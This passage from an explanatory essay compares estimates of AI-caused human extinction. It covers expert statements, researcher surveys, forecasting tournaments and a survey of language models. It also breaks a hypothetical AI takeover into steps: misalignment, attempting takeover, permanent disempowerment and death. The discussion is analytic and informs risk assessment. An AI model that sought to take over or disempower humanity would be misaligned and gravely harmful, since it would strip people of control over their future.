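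Other statements don't fully specify the outcome. Samuel Marks, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes could be similarly bad. Permanent enslavement might qualify, and people who worry about existential catastrophe often treat it as equivalent to extinction. Counting such outcomes can change a probability substantially. In the invented example, including permanent disempowerment raises the figure from 6.6% to 18%.

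*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as giving a 10–25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of ...". A collapse with billions of survivors would fit that description. His estimate and those of Hinton, Hubinger and Yudkowsky are answers to different questions. Hubinger's has a ten-year deadline, and Yudkowsky's near-certainty assumes that somebody builds superintelligence with methods like today's. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes the four estimates as "different numbers on the same claim", that the default course is unsafe, and all four men would probably agree with that claim.

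In April 2023, Paul Christiano published separate probabilities for different outcomes in *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of people building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same ten years. The 20% is made up of 11% for most people dying after a takeover and 9% for most people dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, so he thought a takeover would kill most people about half the time. The 46% is the sum of the 22% for takeover, the same 9%, and 15% for other kinds of ruin, such as a permanent dystopia.

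*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Christiano at 46%, which is more than double the probability he gave to most people dying. The figure therefore can't be his estimate of extinction, which would require everyone to die. He also warned readers to treat his numbers as having about half a significant figure.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the best-known survey in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Everyone estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. Each person also received one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or "similarly permanent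 and severe disempowerment".

| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

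These answers don't fit together well. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Assuming very capable AI should also raise the estimates, unless weaker AI is more dangerous, but the question with this assumption has the lowest mean. That question's format may partly explain the low mean, because people had to divide 100% among outcomes from very good to very bad.

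Only the last question in the table conditions on capability, and it doesn't distinguish between the two upper levels in the formula. A machine that outdoes every worker might still be unable to defeat humanity. The researchers expected a gap between those levels. Their median probability that AI would be vastly better than humans was 10% two years after high-level machine intelligence and 60% after thirty years.

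The researchers' forecasts of capability also depended heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2047, but for every *occupation* the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. These are nearly the same achievement, yet an estimate of the risk up to 2047 would be much lower if it used the occupation forecast.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and critics have suggested that worried people were more likely to do so. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that participants who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is good evidence against the claim that committed campaigners produced the result, but it also means that the figure comes partly from people who had hardly considered the question.

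Katja Grace, who has led the survey since 2016, thinks it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, but she suspects the share is low because some people mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Reporting the result as a 5% chance that everyone dies is therefore misleading. The median for extremely bad outcomes has stayed at 5% since the first survey in 2016. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when Grace wrote her reply in October 2025.

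Other groups give very different answers to similar questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from the audience at a public event at Harvard, before the event began. They had chosen to attend, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and their question added a remark about AI development continuing unimpeded. Unimpeded development makes high capability more likely, so the remark may account for some of the increase.

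Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Assuming such AI exists, three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, while 38% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave at least 10%. Because both groups made this assumption, their different views about when such AI will arrive can't fully explain the gap. However, people who expect it sooner may also think there will be less time to make it safe.

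In the most recent survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 language models the first question in the table, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures. The models' agreement is little evidence about the real risk, because they learned from what people write about it, including the published surveys. Kauk found references to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the models' explanations.

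### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasters with a good record might do better than AI researchers, who have no special training in prediction. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people who had predicted near-term events unusually accurately, for a tournament. It had 169 participants and rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

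The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The tournament counted an outcome with up to 5,000 survivors as extinction. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Both groups therefore thought such a catastrophe several times more likely than extinction, so a single p(doom) figure would leave out this difference.

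The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into good shared predictions, but after months of argument the two groups still hadn't converged in most categories of risk, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025.

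Both groups underestimated AI progress, however. Longterm Wiki reports that superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the AI advances that later happened, and experts 24.6%. This is a reason to expect AI to reach each level sooner than they estimated. It is much weaker evidence about what AI would do at that level, and nobody can score those predictions yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, describes a round in which panellists forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how well models would do on METR's time-horizon measure. In the next round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's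 population, first from any cause and then directly from AI. More than seven billion people could survive such a catastrophe, so the answers won't show how likely extinction is. The formula also requires the chance of the catastrophe at each level of capability, which can't be worked out from separate forecasts of capability and catastrophe.

Even a careful panel's results can be misreported. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. It first published this figure as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

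### Whether people disagree about capability

Two people who report very different risks may disagree about how capable AI will become or about what would happen if it became that capable. *Why They Disagree* offers some evidence on which disagreement matters more. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast and compared 7,526 pairs of conflicting conclusions about existential risk. They looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled all their other differences.

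Causal claims made up 40.1% of these roots, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0%, and values 11.1%. Definitions made up most of the rest. In the formula, forecasts mostly correspond to the chance of reaching each level, and causal claims to the chance of the outcome given a level. The match is loose because the study has no separate category for capability. A forecast might be about regulation, and a causal claim might be about whether AI can improve itself.

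The study's comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows both kinds of disagreement. One of their three root disagreements is whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four further disagreements depend on it. Another is whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a catastrophic failure. The two could disagree on this second question even if they agreed on when AI will surpass people.

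In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 forecasters and experts, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, spend weeks discussing their differences. The worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Yet the groups almost agreed about capability. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%.

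If such AI is necessary for the catastrophe, dividing the probability of the catastrophe by the probability of such AI gives a rough estimate of how likely the catastrophe is once that AI exists, about 23% for the worried group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Nearly all of the 170-fold disagreement is therefore about what happens after AI overtakes people at most work. Some of it may still be about capability, because AI that does nearly every job better than a person has only a limited advantage, and the two sides may disagree about whether it would go on to become unstoppable. We could tell only if the forecasters had separately estimated the chance of AI reaching each level of capability.

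### Prophecies and guesses

Michael Vermeer, who led the RAND study of how AI might cause extinction, objects to giving such probabilities at all. He told the Los Angeles Times that these predictions are "better understood as prophecies" than as forecasts, because they all depend on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that people who give these numbers usually know very little about the fields an extinction would come from.

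There is strong evidence that these estimates are easily swayed. In one experiment, college graduates gave estimates of AI risk that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace and colleagues cite this result as a caution about their own survey, though they doubt that AI researchers would change their answers nearly as much.

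The objection is weaker for the part of the formula that forecasts capability, because those forecasts are at least partly testable, as the tournament showed, and AI researchers know something about the subject. But whether AI with a given set of abilities could kill everyone is mostly a question for biologists, engineers and military planners. Benthall points out that in many scenarios a virus or a nuclear war kills people, so the risk depends on facts about viruses and weapons that AI researchers have not established. Hardly anyone is an expert on extremely capable AI, because nobody has seen such a system.

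AI Impacts defends asking for guesses because a government deciding whether to regulate AI has to act on some view of the future anyway, and because the survey disproves the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. Both points are right, but they are better reasons to take the danger seriously than to trust any particular figure. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, as Vermeer objects, then nobody can be confident that it is tiny either. His own view that extinction would be very hard to bring about is also a rough estimate of probability.

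### Long chains and separate routes

An estimate can also be too low because it multiplies too many steps. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's chance of winning was about 2%. He won, and although a single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances at the later ones should go up. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy".

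Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI used six steps, with probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Each figure assumed that the earlier steps had happened, so he didn't make Silver's mistake. But a little caution at each step can make the product much lower. If every figure were ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product would be almost 13%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. His estimate covered only the years before 2070 and one type of scenario, as a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results* points out.

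We can break the invented figures from the start of this section into steps in the same way. Each number below is the probability of a step, given that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Bounded superiority | Extreme capability |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is misaligned | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It tries to take over | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| It succeeds for good | 0.2 | 1 |
| Everyone dies | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All four steps | 0.01 | 0.2 |

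Writing out the steps makes it easier to notice a capability slide in just one of them. Someone who assumed that AI with bounded superiority would also be certain to win would change 0.2 to 1 in the third row, raising the chance of extinction at that level from 0.01 to 0.05.

For extreme capability, the first three steps multiply to 0.4, which is the whole chance of permanent disempowerment. For bounded superiority, they multiply to only 0.04, but the chance in the earlier table was 0.1, so the other 0.06 must come from a different route, such as gradual disempowerment. Someone who considered only takeover would miss more than half of the risk from bounded superiority, however carefully they estimated each step.

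The probabilities of different routes can be added if no two of the routes can both happen. If both can happen, adding counts some futures twice. This matters little when the chances are small. Two independent routes with chances of 4% and 6% have a combined chance of 9.8%, close to the 10% that adding gives. With chances of 40% and 50%, the combined chance is 70%, but adding gives 90%. Adding also overstates the total if one route already includes another. When Christiano worked out his 46%, he added only the 9% for deaths from causes other than takeover, because deaths that follow a takeover are already part of the chance of takeover.
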